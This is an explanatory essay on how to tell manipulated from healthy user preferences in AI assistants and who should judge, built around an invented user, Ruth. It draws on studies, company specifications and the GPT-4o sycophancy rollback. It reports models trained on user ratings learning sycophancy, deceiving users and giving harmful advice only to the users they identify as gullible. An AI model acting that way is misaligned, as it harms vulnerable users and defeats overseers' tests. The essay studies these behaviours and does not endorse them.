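# Telling manipulated from healthy user preferences in AI systems: the standards and who should judge

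## What it means for a user's preference to be manipulated

AI assistants such as ChatGPT learn part of their behaviour from what people approve of, and they also influence what they approve of. Preference manipulation means changing what a person wants by methods that fail some test of legitimacy. A preference that passes the test counts as healthy, even if it leads to an unwise choice. Researchers have proposed several tests but haven't agreed on one, or on who should apply it.

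In an invented case, Ruth does the accounts for a building firm and is tired of it. One evening she asks an assistant whether she should quit. It replies warmly that her frustration makes sense and that she deserves better. She comes back nearly every evening for a month, and each time the assistant agrees with whatever she says about her manager, her prospects and her talents. At the start she was unsure whether to quit and had no attachment to the assistant. By the end she wants to quit, and she also wants to keep discussing it with the assistant rather than with her brother, who asks awkward questions about her savings.

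Ruth has beliefs that someone could check, such as her belief that she would find another job within weeks. She also has a preference about her current job and a separate preference for this agreeable assistant. An outsider could assess what the assistant said without knowing what became of Ruth. If she wants to quit only because she believes she would find work quickly, correcting that belief may be all the help she needs, but it would not change how much she likes the assistant's company.

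There is experimental evidence that this last preference changes independently. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions seek friendship and others avoid it, and assigned participants to versions at random. In the first session, people rated the friendship-seeking versions 11 percentage points more engaging than the versions that avoided friendship, but by the twentieth the gap was about 4. Sadness at parting from the AI nevertheless grew over the month, and the friendship-seeking versions left people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Across the whole trial, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking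 it less. The friendship-seeking versions accounted for a modest part of that pattern, roughly one extra person for every 23 exposed to them. The trial varied friendliness, not agreement, so it is similar to Ruth's month but not the same.

### How assistants learn from approval

Developers first train a language model on a large amount of text and then on examples of good answers. Next, they use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and the developers use these picks to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will prefer. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score r and sets the probability that a person picks A over B at 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A scores one point higher. The language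 model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

Companies also use other signals in training. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company concluded that such ratings can favour agreeable answers and began withdrawing the update within days.

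The recipe treats a person's preference as something already there, which the picks reveal with some noise. That assumption is doubtful even before the assistant has any influence. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and then justify their choices. On some trials, Wu showed them the response they had rejected as if they had picked it. They did not object in 91% of 200 such swaps, and some explained in detail why the rejected response was better. These people were judging unfamiliar text in which they had no stake, and Ruth surely knows her own mind about her job better. But Wu also points to earlier experiments in which a similar swap altered people's later choices, so telling people what they prefer can change what they prefer.

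An assistant can earn a higher score from Ruth by giving her better answers or by changing her so that she rates its answers more highly, and the score doesn't show which it did. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) states the problem formally: standard methods assume that preferences are fixed, and when preferences do change, those methods most closely match objectives that reward a system for changing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that current training "may" reward models for manipulating users.

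In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had a safety-trained language model talk to simulated users and repeatedly retrained it on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users described a temptation such as drug use and approved of replies that encouraged it. Within a few rounds, the model learned to give such replies. When only 2% of users approved of them, the model learned to identify those users from cues in their background and still gave everyone else sound advice.

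Since another language model played the users, the experiment cannot show how often real people would reward such replies. It does show that a small model will learn to give them if they are rewarded. The strength of this loop in practice depends on whose approval is used to train the model. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score it, so it can only learn what raters in general approve of. Ruth's own ratings could teach it what she approves of. Agreeing with her each evening to win that evening's approval would be enough to sustain the loop, even if the assistant weren't working towards a result four weeks away.

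### Permissible and impermissible change

Teachers, friends and good novels change what people want all the time, so influence alone does not make a preference manipulated. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, therefore distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change, and both from outright manipulation. They use "preference" broadly, for any mental process, deliberate or automatic, that makes a person like or dislike something. Preferences in this sense shape a person's behaviour, but they also change with the person's surroundings, abilities and, above all, behaviour. For example, Ruth's habit of opening the assistant after supper could create a liking for it that she did not have before.

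Franklin and colleagues separate acceptable from unacceptable change using "preference-change preferences", a person's preferences about how her preferences form. They argue that people have good reason to want methods of change that are not manipulative, are meant to serve the person's interest, and help her reach goals she already has. On that view, learning is acceptable but an induced addiction is not. Suppose the assistant had helped Ruth list her reasons, work out how long her savings would last and look at actual vacancies, and she had then decided to quit. Her preference would have changed just as much, but few people would object.

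One of the conditions for not being manipulated is that the method be "not manipulative", which is circular. Franklin and colleagues partly address this with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea that influence is manipulative when it fails to engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. That helps with Ruth's case but doesn't settle it, because the assistant discussed her reasons with her every night but never gave her an opposing one.

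*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a quantitative test. Because preferences change naturally, its concern is with large or rapid shifts driven mainly by the system, especially those that leave the person worse off. The test compares how a person's preferences develop under the assistant with how they would have developed under a baseline, such as a human tutor in education. The total divergence over a period must stay within a budget B, and no single step may exceed a limit δmax. This has the merit of being checkable in principle, but size and speed alone are poor guides to legitimacy. One blunt conversation with her brother might change Ruth's preferences more in an evening than the assistant did in a month, and nobody would say he had manipulated her.

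### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) examine the term "manipulation" itself, which Franklin and colleagues rely on. They reviewed definitions of manipulation between people, found that these draw on four features (incentive, intent, covertness and harm), and asked what each would mean in a machine.

A system has an incentive to change something about a person if the change raises the system's reward in training. One can check for this by drawing a causal diagram and looking for a path from the system's action, through that change, to its reward. In Ruth's case, the assistant's agreement tonight would strengthen her taste for agreement, which would lead to a thumbs-up tomorrow. The path exists if the developer trains on her ratings. Otherwise, the assistant may still agree with her because earlier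 raters liked agreement, but nothing rewarded it for changing Ruth. An incentive doesn't show that a system manipulates people, since the system may never act on it. Systems can also manipulate people without an incentive, because they learned to do so from novels and internet text.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, in which the person knows about the influence and assents to it, and from coercion, in which she knows about it but does not assent. Ruth knows that she is talking to a machine and can read every word it writes. She probably does not know that training favoured agreeable replies, or that if she had been less certain, she would have got an equally warm answer in favour of staying. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a general answer to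 whether such ignorance makes the influence covert, since users don't know so many things about these systems. Asking Ruth would not settle it either, because the question itself may prompt her to say yes.

Harm may be the most contested criterion, although it looks like the easiest. On the account that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it. Applying this to Ruth requires knowing how she would have fared without these conversations, which is unclear because she might have spent the month talking to her brother or to a rival company's chatbot instead. Comparing her with how she was before the conversations doesn't solve the problem, since people change anyway, often for the better. Even if the new job turns out to suit her, she could still object that the assistant bypassed her judgment, which some writers count as a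 harm in itself.

Another question is whether manipulation requires intent. Carroll and colleagues ascribe intent to a system when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They add that this implies nothing about consciousness and does not excuse the designers. Requiring intent makes manipulation hard to identify, because nobody has an accepted method for finding plans inside a language model. But without that requirement, the definition would include accidents, such as a system randomly trying a harmful reply once during training. Laws for human traders also differ on this point, as market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

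The model's own written reasoning adds little evidence about whether it planned to manipulate the user. When Williams and colleagues gave one of their trained models a private scratchpad, it nearly always defended its harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often showed a willingness to deceive the user for the user's supposed benefit. But such text may not reflect the process that produced the answer. Behaviour is perhaps better evidence. If a model encourages gullible users but gives independent-minded users sound advice, reward has shaped a systematic difference in how it treats them. That difference is not an accident, but it doesn't establish that the model had a plan.

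So Ruth's assistant plausibly had an incentive, was covert about its training but open about everything else, and did harm on some comparisons. If manipulation requires intent, the assistant probably didn't manipulate her. But intent matters most for blame. It seems reasonable to leave it out when deciding whether to take Ruth's wish to quit at face value, because a preference can be distorted unintentionally.

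### Why sycophancy is a different fault

Much of what went wrong in Ruth's month is more commonly called sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) give it three conditions: the user offers a cue, such as a belief or a view of herself; the assistant shifts towards it; and the shift reduces accuracy or independent reasoning, or leaves out a correction that was due. They test the third condition by asking whether a knowledgeable, honest and objective adviser would have told the user something materially different. On the first evening, the assistant acknowledged that Ruth was frustrated, which was ordinary empathy. But when she claimed that she would find a better post in a fortnight, the assistant agreed without grounds, which was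 sycophancy even if she turned out to be right.

All three conditions concern the exchange itself, not what Ruth wanted before or after it. Du, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, add that a human flatterer acts on purpose and for gain, whereas an assistant flatters without intention, as a result of its training, and mostly after the user has taken a position. Such an assistant could flatter someone for a year without changing what she wants. If Ruth had already handed in her notice, for example, a month of praise for her courage would have been sycophantic but might not have changed anything she wanted.

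An AI system can also change what a user wants without flattering her. In another setting built by Williams and colleagues, the assistant had to book a trip with a tool that failed, and users marked it down for admitting the failure. Some trained versions learned to discourage the user from going instead, by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather, which involves neither praise nor agreement. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a slower form, in which a system that appears to serve a user's wishes gradually shifts them towards its own ends, such as what is commercially valuable. This is a warning about what personalised systems might do, whereas the booking assistant's behaviour has been observed, though only with simulated users.

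Sycophancy and manipulation overlap when an assistant changes what a user wants by agreeing with them, as seems to have happened during Ruth's month. She floated the idea of quitting, the assistant endorsed it, and the next evening she started from the endorsed version. The difference still matters for testing. Williams and colleagues ran standard sycophancy tests on their manipulative models, and the scores had often not risen at all. A developer who tests only for sycophancy could therefore pass a manipulative model, and could remove the sycophancy without removing the manipulation.

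### Four candidate judges

Developers could decide which changes of preference are acceptable, since they choose the reward signals. OpenAI wrote after its 2025 update that it was ultimately responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly. Users could decide for themselves, by stating what they want to want (a meta-preference) or by still standing behind a change when they look back on it (reflective endorsement). Independent reviewers from outside the company, who test its systems or audit its tests, could also decide, although experts still use competing definitions of sycophancy. Legislatures, regulators and courts could set rules that bind every developer.

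## The case for letting developers set the line

The simplest argument for letting developers decide which preferences to serve is that they can't avoid doing so. When Ruth writes that she deserves better than the building firm, the assistant could agree, disagree or ask about her savings, and the company that trained it has already made one of these replies more likely than the others. A developer that refused to take a view would still have to choose a reward signal, and the model would learn whatever behaviour that signal rewarded.

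OpenAI (2025) makes a practical version of this argument in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The company writes default rules because it thinks relying on broad principles alone would be impractical and make a model's behaviour harder to predict, although a model could in theory work out how to treat many requests that way. OpenAI also could not realistically wait for users to agree on what they want. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that users complained when the assistant was too affirming and again when it became cold.

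Developers also have information that outsiders lack. They hold the training data, know which reward signals they changed and when, and can study large numbers of real conversations. An outside researcher can send test prompts to a model, but usually can't tell which change in training produced a new behavior or how the model responds to ordinary users.

Developers can also act quickly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. In March 2026, it adjusted another model to use fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…", that tempt users to keep talking. A legislature could hardly have dealt with either problem that quickly, and seems unlikely to want to legislate about teasers at all.

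These are good reasons for developers to make the first decision, but weaker reasons for them to make the final one, partly because their information has a large gap. Anderson and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe whether a conversation later changed what the user did or helped with the original problem. A developer could count Ruth's visits and read every word she typed without learning whether she found another job.

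### What the companies have written down

The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override root rules in a conversation, and only OpenAI can set system rules. Instructions from businesses that build products on the models come next, followed by instructions from users, and then guidelines, which context alone can override. At the start of the document, OpenAI also commits to not allowing its models to be used for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy". Few people would object to that commitment, but it doesn't specify how a model should handle Ruth's case.

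The rules on sycophancy are more specific. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) sets out how their wording has changed. Since February 2025, the Spec has had a section saying that the assistant "should not change its stance solely to agree with the user" and should behave like "a firm sounding board" rather than a sponge that doles out praise. The assistant can still sympathize, and it can agree when it has grounds to. A passage on mental health from October 2025 asks it to affirm a user's emotional experience without affirming an "ungrounded belief" that might lead to distress. The model has to decide which beliefs are ungrounded. Ruth's frustration is real, but her hope of a new post within two weeks may or may not count as an ungrounded belief.

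The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the sycophancy rule in the February 2025 version as a user-level default, which means a user can explicitly override it. If Ruth wrote "just cheer me on tonight", the assistant could do so. But her habit of coming back for agreement should not count as permission, because only guidelines can be overridden by hints such as a user's history. This distinction is sensible because if Ruth has rewarded agreement for a month, the assistant itself may have led her to do it.

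OpenAI gives users stronger protection against reliance than against flattery. In October 2025, it added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the assistant. So Ruth may waive her protection against flattery, but not against an assistant that draws her away from her brother. OpenAI generally leaves so much to users because it wants to avoid paternalism, but it evidently decided that some paternalism was worthwhile here.

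The line has also moved. According to the wordings Ye and colleagues quote, the April 2025 version of the Spec ruled out even white lies, but by December it described them as something that "may be taken too far", for example when they amount to sycophancy and go against the user's best interest. The later wording seems to permit some white lies and leave the model to judge which ones serve the user. This change replaced a rule that anyone could check with a judgment about someone's long-term interest.

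Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its equivalent document a constitution. The 2023 version included an instruction to choose the response "least intended to build a relationship with the user". The January 2026 version, as Ye and colleagues quote it, treats the matter as part of concern for the user's wellbeing. Claude should avoid being sycophantic or "trying to foster excessive engagement", and Anthropic describes flattery, manipulation, fostering isolation and enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive.

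Anthropic's 2026 constitution accepts the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, so someone who wants working code need not sit through a lesson in how to write it. This is a form of the reflective endorsement test, except that the model has to predict the answer during the conversation, such as whether Ruth would look back and be glad that she spent those evenings with the assistant. Anthropic asks Claude to consider such questions and use its own judgment, whereas OpenAI tells its assistant more directly to support the user's other ties.

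### Accuracy, character and omission

Ye and colleagues think the two companies object to sycophancy for different reasons. On their reading, OpenAI sees it mainly as a failure to give accurate information, so it focuses on the user's claims and opinions. Anthropic sees it as a failure of character in a trusted companion, so it focuses on how the assistant treats the person. They add that neither company clearly addresses subtler behaviour such as hedging, selective framing or leaving out opposing views.

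The contrast fits the early texts reasonably well, but OpenAI's later ones less well. The later rules on distress and real-world ties concern the person far more than the facts, although OpenAI does not classify them as rules about sycophancy. In August 2026, OpenAI also clarified how its assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which again concerns accuracy. The company now appears to hold both views in different parts of one document.

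Anthropic's practice also makes the contrast less clear. When it measured sycophancy in 2026, its classifier assessed willingness to push back, maintain positions when challenged, give praise in proportion to merit and speak frankly, according to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Much of this concerns claims and opinions, which may be easier to count than character traits, even for a company that writes about character.

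The criticism about omission is right about the passages on sycophancy but too strong for the documents as a whole. OpenAI's honesty rules cover deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding, and its rule against steering users with an agenda covers selective emphasis. Anthropic's constitution counts selective emphasis and misleading framing as ways to deceive. Both companies therefore prohibit some omissions, but they classify them as dishonesty.

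That matters because these rules depend on something like purpose. Suppose the assistant never mentions Ruth's savings because training favoured replies that didn't spoil the mood. It has no agenda of its own, and a tester may not be able to establish that it withheld anything deliberately. A developer could read its own rule as covering this case or not. A rule that asked whether the reply left out something Ruth needed, whatever the cause, would be easier to apply and harder to interpret away.

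### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's rules already prohibited sycophancy when it released the most sycophantic model it has publicly admitted to. It published a short account of what went wrong while withdrawing the update, then a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, new ways of using memory, and the reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so generally.

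Before release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide on deployment specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers, who try out a model by talking to it, said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

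The company's numbers were favourable, but a few experts were uneasy. It decided to launch because the trial users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong. No outside body had to approve the release.

OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and finished it the next day. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first account, which Ye and colleagues quote, OpenAI described the withdrawn model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and acknowledged that such interactions can cause distress.

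The company also promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when the evidence was not numerical. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, let some users opt in to try models early, and announce even subtle updates.

This episode gives considerable support to the case for developers. OpenAI reversed the update within days, and nobody outside the company could have explained how the reward signals interacted. But OpenAI reversed it only after the model had reached ChatGPT's users. The episode is also evidence that a written standard is not enough. *SpecEval* (2025) cites it as an example of the gap between what developers promise in their specifications and what their models do.

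The more serious weakness is that OpenAI relied on users' approval twice. Their ratings helped to train the model, and how much they liked the result then helped to clear it for release. A model that had learned to please people was bound to do well in a test of whether it pleased them. If Ruth had been in the A/B test, her response would probably have counted in the model's favour. Some people used their own judgment and noticed something wrong, but OpenAI had no agreed way to weigh that judgment against the numbers.

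### What developers have measured since

OpenAI reported that GPT-5, launched in August 2025, included changes meant to reduce sycophancy. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI and another company claim reductions, but they want independent evaluation of whether sycophancy has fallen and which kind, since at least one outside test still found GPT-5 substantially sycophantic when giving personal advice. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its faster model, to recognise distress better, with guidance from mental health experts. It then reported that the model handled such conversations as well as its own slower reasoning model, but the announcement gives no scores.

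*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), by two people who work on the Spec, describes a broader set of evaluations that OpenAI has since built to measure how well models follow the document. These address part of the complaint about the gap between promise and behaviour, but they can't show that OpenAI chose the right rules. A perfect score on a rule that lets users waive protection against flattery, for example, wouldn't show whether the rule is too lax.

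Anthropic has published more informative figures. Its automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which people had asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and, in the passage that Willison quotes, 38% in those about spirituality. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide for someone asking about a marriage. Only a developer could easily produce figures like these, because they come from people with real problems rather than from invented prompts.

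Anthropic also compared conversations in which users pushed back against Claude with those in which they did not. Ye and colleagues report a sycophancy rate of 18% with pushback and 9% without. Pushback may well increase sycophancy, but this observational comparison does not establish that it doubles the rate, because people may push back more on subjects where Claude is already prone to give way. The measure could also contribute to the difference, since one sign of sycophancy was failing to maintain a position when challenged, which can only happen if somebody challenges the model.

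Anthropic then used its findings to train later models on synthetic examples, and reported that sycophancy in relationship conversations fell by roughly half in Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, with improvements in other domains as well. The developers' case is strongest here, because a company found a specific fault in ordinary use, trained against it and checked again. Still, Anthropic itself chose the signs of sycophancy, built the classifier and trained the models. The signs it chose are also fairly overt, so an assistant that spoke frankly to Ruth about her manager and praised her only moderately, but never raised the question of money, might pass.

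### A judge with revenue at stake

Anderson and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental than poor tests. Usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction, even when a person would be better off with less of it. Training has a similar effect, because it is easy to record immediately whether a user liked a reply, while regret or progress towards a goal appears weeks later, if anyone measures it at all. A developer can sincerely want to serve Ruth's long-term interest and still optimise for her satisfaction that evening, because that is the data it has.

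On this view, the company that profits from Ruth's visits also decides how many are too many, designs the test and judges the results. This is uncomfortable even if the company acts in good faith. OpenAI could reasonably have weighed the evidence on the GPT-4o update in several ways, and it chose the one that let the release go ahead.

OpenAI has continued to act on user approval since then. It says it shortened one model's default thinking time in January 2026 after observing that users preferred faster responses, and in March it said that improvements to another model's tone and conversational flow directly reflected user feedback. Neither change necessarily harmed anyone, and people are entitled to prefer quick answers. But the changes show that a company can conclude that approval was a misleading guide on flattery and still rely on it elsewhere, with no outsider in a position to say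 where it should stop.

Developers have several replies, one of which is competition. OpenAI gives businesses that build on its models broad latitude, trusting that those that restrict their users too much will be less competitive. Competition may protect people from an assistant that refuses too much, but it offers much less reassurance about one that agrees too much. Of the 106 experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed, 74.5% agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses. If they are right, Ruth could leave an honest assistant for one that flatters her.

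A better reply is that developers have sometimes overridden what users liked. OpenAI withdrew an update that its trial users had liked, and in February 2026 it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite protests from users who were attached to it. It also cut back the teasers, which presumably had kept some people talking. But a company can annoy some customers without much harm to its business, especially when bad publicity or the cost of maintaining an old model gives it another reason to act. These decisions show that developers don't decide every question by revenue, but not what they would do if serving users well were expensive and nobody was checking.

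Publication is the most substantial answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a public framework that people can inspect and debate, and as a target that its models do not yet fully meet. OpenAI has also revised the Spec in response to public input, which it gathered through what it calls a collective alignment process. Because the rules were public, critics could call the April 2025 model a breach of OpenAI's own rules, and anyone can now see that the rule on white lies changed. But outsiders can only compare the text with the behaviour they can observe. They can't inspect the trial results behind a release, or check a figure such as Anthropic's 9% against the conversations it came from.

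Even the critics leave much of the work to developers. Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer at least one widely accessible mode that they train and evaluate for long-term wellbeing, using measures such as later regret and progress towards goals. Users would opt in, choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach, and could still overrule it. As a coach, it would have to give Ruth reasons for disagreeing with her. Ruth would decide whether to hear about her savings, but developers would still build the mode and choose how to measure wellbeing.

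## The case for letting users judge their own preferences

If Ruth quits and finds no other job, her savings run out, while the developer loses nothing. She therefore has a stronger reason than anyone else to get the decision right. She may also know things she never typed, such as that the building firm is losing contracts or that her brother has disapproved of every job she ever took. The assistant sees only a few paragraphs an evening, as would an outsider who read the whole log.

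A user who prefers comfort to correction isn't necessarily making a mistake. Someone whose manager has corrected her all day can reasonably want an hour of sympathy, recognize it as sympathy, and take her financial questions elsewhere. People ask the same of their friends, and a friend who responds to every complaint with financial advice isn't obviously better than one who sympathizes.

There is also reason to distrust outsiders who say that Ruth can't really want flattery. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), the economist Robert Sugden objects to the common argument that because obesity is bad for people, obese people must be reasoning badly. Those who make this argument don't identify any mistake in the reasoning. Critics of agreeable assistants can easily argue in the same way that because flattery is bad for people, those who enjoy it must be confused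 about what they want. That may be true of Ruth, but anyone who claims it should show what her mistake is.

These arguments give users a strong claim to judge matters they can see and a weaker one for matters they can't. A person who bears the consequences of a decision is motivated to judge well, but that doesn't mean she knows how training affected the assistant's replies.

### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

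The best-known standard of this kind comes from *Nudge* (2008), by Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler. A nudge steers people by changing how options are presented without removing any, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out. Thaler and Sunstein wrote that nudges should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". If we apply this standard to an assistant, Ruth judges whether the month did her good.

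Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of the phrase. Sometimes they mean what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Ruth has never been in that condition, so someone has to guess what she would choose, and the guess will probably resemble the guesser's own view of what is good for her. Even without her errors, there might be no single answer. Customers in a cafeteria choose differently depending on how the food is laid out, and Sugden sees no reason to assume that the layout wouldn't affect perfectly rational customers too.

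At other times Thaler and Sunstein mean a preference that a person acknowledges but fails to act on. Thaler once took a bowl of cashews away from his dinner guests, who were spoiling their appetites, and they thanked him. This meaning is much closer to people's own judgment, but it covers fewer cases. Sugden imagines a man called Bill who has eaten a fatty diet for years, believing it was sensible. Bill may be wrong about the diet's effect on his heart, but he isn't acting against his own better judgment, so an expert who steers him towards vegetables is overruling him.

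Sunstein replies that he and Thaler never denied being paternalists. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), he compares a good nudge to a satellite navigation device, which can find a better route than the driver can but leaves the destination to her. The "as judged by themselves" standard is meant to limit this mild kind of paternalism. He also disputes Sugden's guess that few people admit to problems of self-control. When he asked about 200 people online, 70% said they had one. But he first told them that many people believe they have such a problem, and his examples were eating, smoking, drinking and saving, so the result is weak evidence about whether people see a taste for agreeable software as a lapse of self-control. Sugden (2017) stood by his original charge.

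Sugden seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange when it comes to assistants. If Ruth tells the assistant that she ought to stop asking it and ring her brother, a reply that encourages her to ring him meets the standard however we interpret that standard. If she sees nothing wrong with her evenings, anyone who claims that she would "really" prefer a franker assistant is attributing their own judgment to her, though that judgment could still be a good one.

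### Preferences about preferences

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own present or future preferences. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, classify preferences by whether a person likes something and whether she likes that about herself. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes she didn't has a guilty pleasure, while someone who dislikes exercise but wishes she liked it has what they call a guilty hatred. The other two combinations are "righteous" because the person approves of her own taste or distaste.

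The preference-change preferences described earlier are instead about how a preference changes. Ruth might wish she needed less reassurance and be happy to lose that need by talking to her brother, but object if the company got the same result by making the assistant unpleasant.

Ashton and Franklin use these ideas to criticise earlier proposals for stopping recommender systems, the software that picks people's videos and songs, from manipulating users. One proposal has the system serve the preferences a user would have if she had never used it, which removes the incentive to change her. Another penalises the system for "unnatural" shifts, and defines natural shifts as those that random recommendations would have produced. A third stops the algorithm from using changes in the user as a means to its own reward. All three rely only on what caused a change, and Ashton and Franklin argue that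 causes can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. If a recipe app taught him to like them, he would be grateful even though the app had caused the change.

Their argument establishes that nobody can sort good changes from bad by cause alone, but not that meta-preferences are enough. Suppose Ruth wanted to become more confident, and the assistant made her so by praising her for talents she lacks. She would have the preference she wanted, but through a method she would probably reject if she knew about it. Her wishes about the result and the method both matter, but she can only judge the methods she knows about.

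It is also unclear how much authority a meta-preference should have. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak one should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Ruth's vague wish not to need reassurance hardly entitles an assistant to refuse her any on a bad night. They also point out that a person's "true" preferences are usually taken to be the ones she would have if she were calm and fully informed, which already assumes a meta-preference for calm. But some people feel most themselves when they are not calm.

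### How an assistant could ask

One way to learn such preferences is to let people choose settings in advance. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system able to predict how a recommendation would change someone should ask that person's permission first, much as film classifications warn viewers before they watch. Current assistants offer more limited choices. ChatGPT users, for example, can pick a base style such as Friendly and adjust its warmth and enthusiasm (OpenAI, 2026). These settings record how a user wants the assistant to sound now, but not how she wants to change over a month.

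A more useful setting might let her decide, while she is calm, that the assistant must put the case for staying whenever she raises quitting three evenings in a row. But she may later want to switch the setting off in the heat of the moment. Letting her do so immediately would make it fail when she most needs it. Refusing would hold her to her earlier choice, and Sugden, in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, doubts that people want to bind themselves in this way as often as some of his critics suppose. A compromise would be to let her cancel the setting with a day's delay.

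Delayed questions are simpler. Three weeks after a series of conversations, the assistant could ask Ruth whether she is glad she had them, which would catch regrets that a thumbs-up on the night could not. The wording would matter a great deal. *Constructive Alignment* draws on research in which people's expressed preferences varied with whether they had to choose, rate or price the options, and it treats any such question as itself an intervention. Asking Ruth "Did you feel supported?" would leave her with a rather different impression of the conversations than asking "Did it ever disagree with you?"

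Developers could also show people their past conversations. Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender tell a user what it has inferred about her, for example that she likes 1970s musicals, and let her reject the inference. But the choice-swapping experiments described earlier suggest that a page telling Ruth she "values encouragement" could help cause her to value it. If the page instead showed that the assistant agreed with her on 24 of 26 evenings, with links to the conversations, it would leave more of the judgment to her.

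Whichever method a company uses, it also writes the questions and decides when to ask them. Users can hardly be the final judges if the company they are judging has this control.

### Regret as a formula

*Constructive Alignment* turns reflective endorsement into a condition that an AI system must satisfy:

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T)

A trajectory, τ (tau), is the full record of an interaction from step 0 to the last step, T. At each step t, it contains the state of the world (x_t), the person's preferences (θ_t), her beliefs about the world (b_t), what the AI does (a_t) and how the exchange presents information or asks for input (m_t). D_refl measures how dissatisfied she is with the whole trajectory when she judges it by her final preferences, θ_T, and J_refl is the trajectory's score. The system may follow a policy only if J_refl stays within a tolerance, ε_refl.

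The name "reflective endorsement" is misleading for this condition, because a high J_refl means that the user regrets what happened and a score of zero means that she stands by it.

*Constructive Alignment* leaves the exact form of D_refl open. It requires only that the value be high when the person would prefer a readily available revision of what happened, and low when she stably endorses it. For a simple version, let V be the mark out of ten that Ruth would give a month, and let τ′ be the best month she could easily have had instead:

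D_refl(τ; θ_T) = max(0, V(τ′; θ_T) − V(τ; θ_T))

In this example, T is day 28 and the tolerance is 2. In the alternative month, the assistant asks about Ruth's savings in the first week and suggests that she talk to her brother. Suppose that by day 28 she has begun to regret how things went, and rates the actual month 4 and the alternative 9. Her regret is 9 − 4 = 5, which is above the tolerance, so the system fails.

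Now suppose that the same replies have left her fond of the assistant and impatient with her brother. She gives the actual month 8 and the alternative 5. The difference is −3, which the formula counts as 0, so the system passes with the best possible score. It passes in this case because the replies changed her more than they did in the first.

In practice, nobody can observe θ_T directly, so the system must infer it from what the person does, says and rates. That evidence includes the same approval signals that caused the original problem.

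### When the judge has changed too

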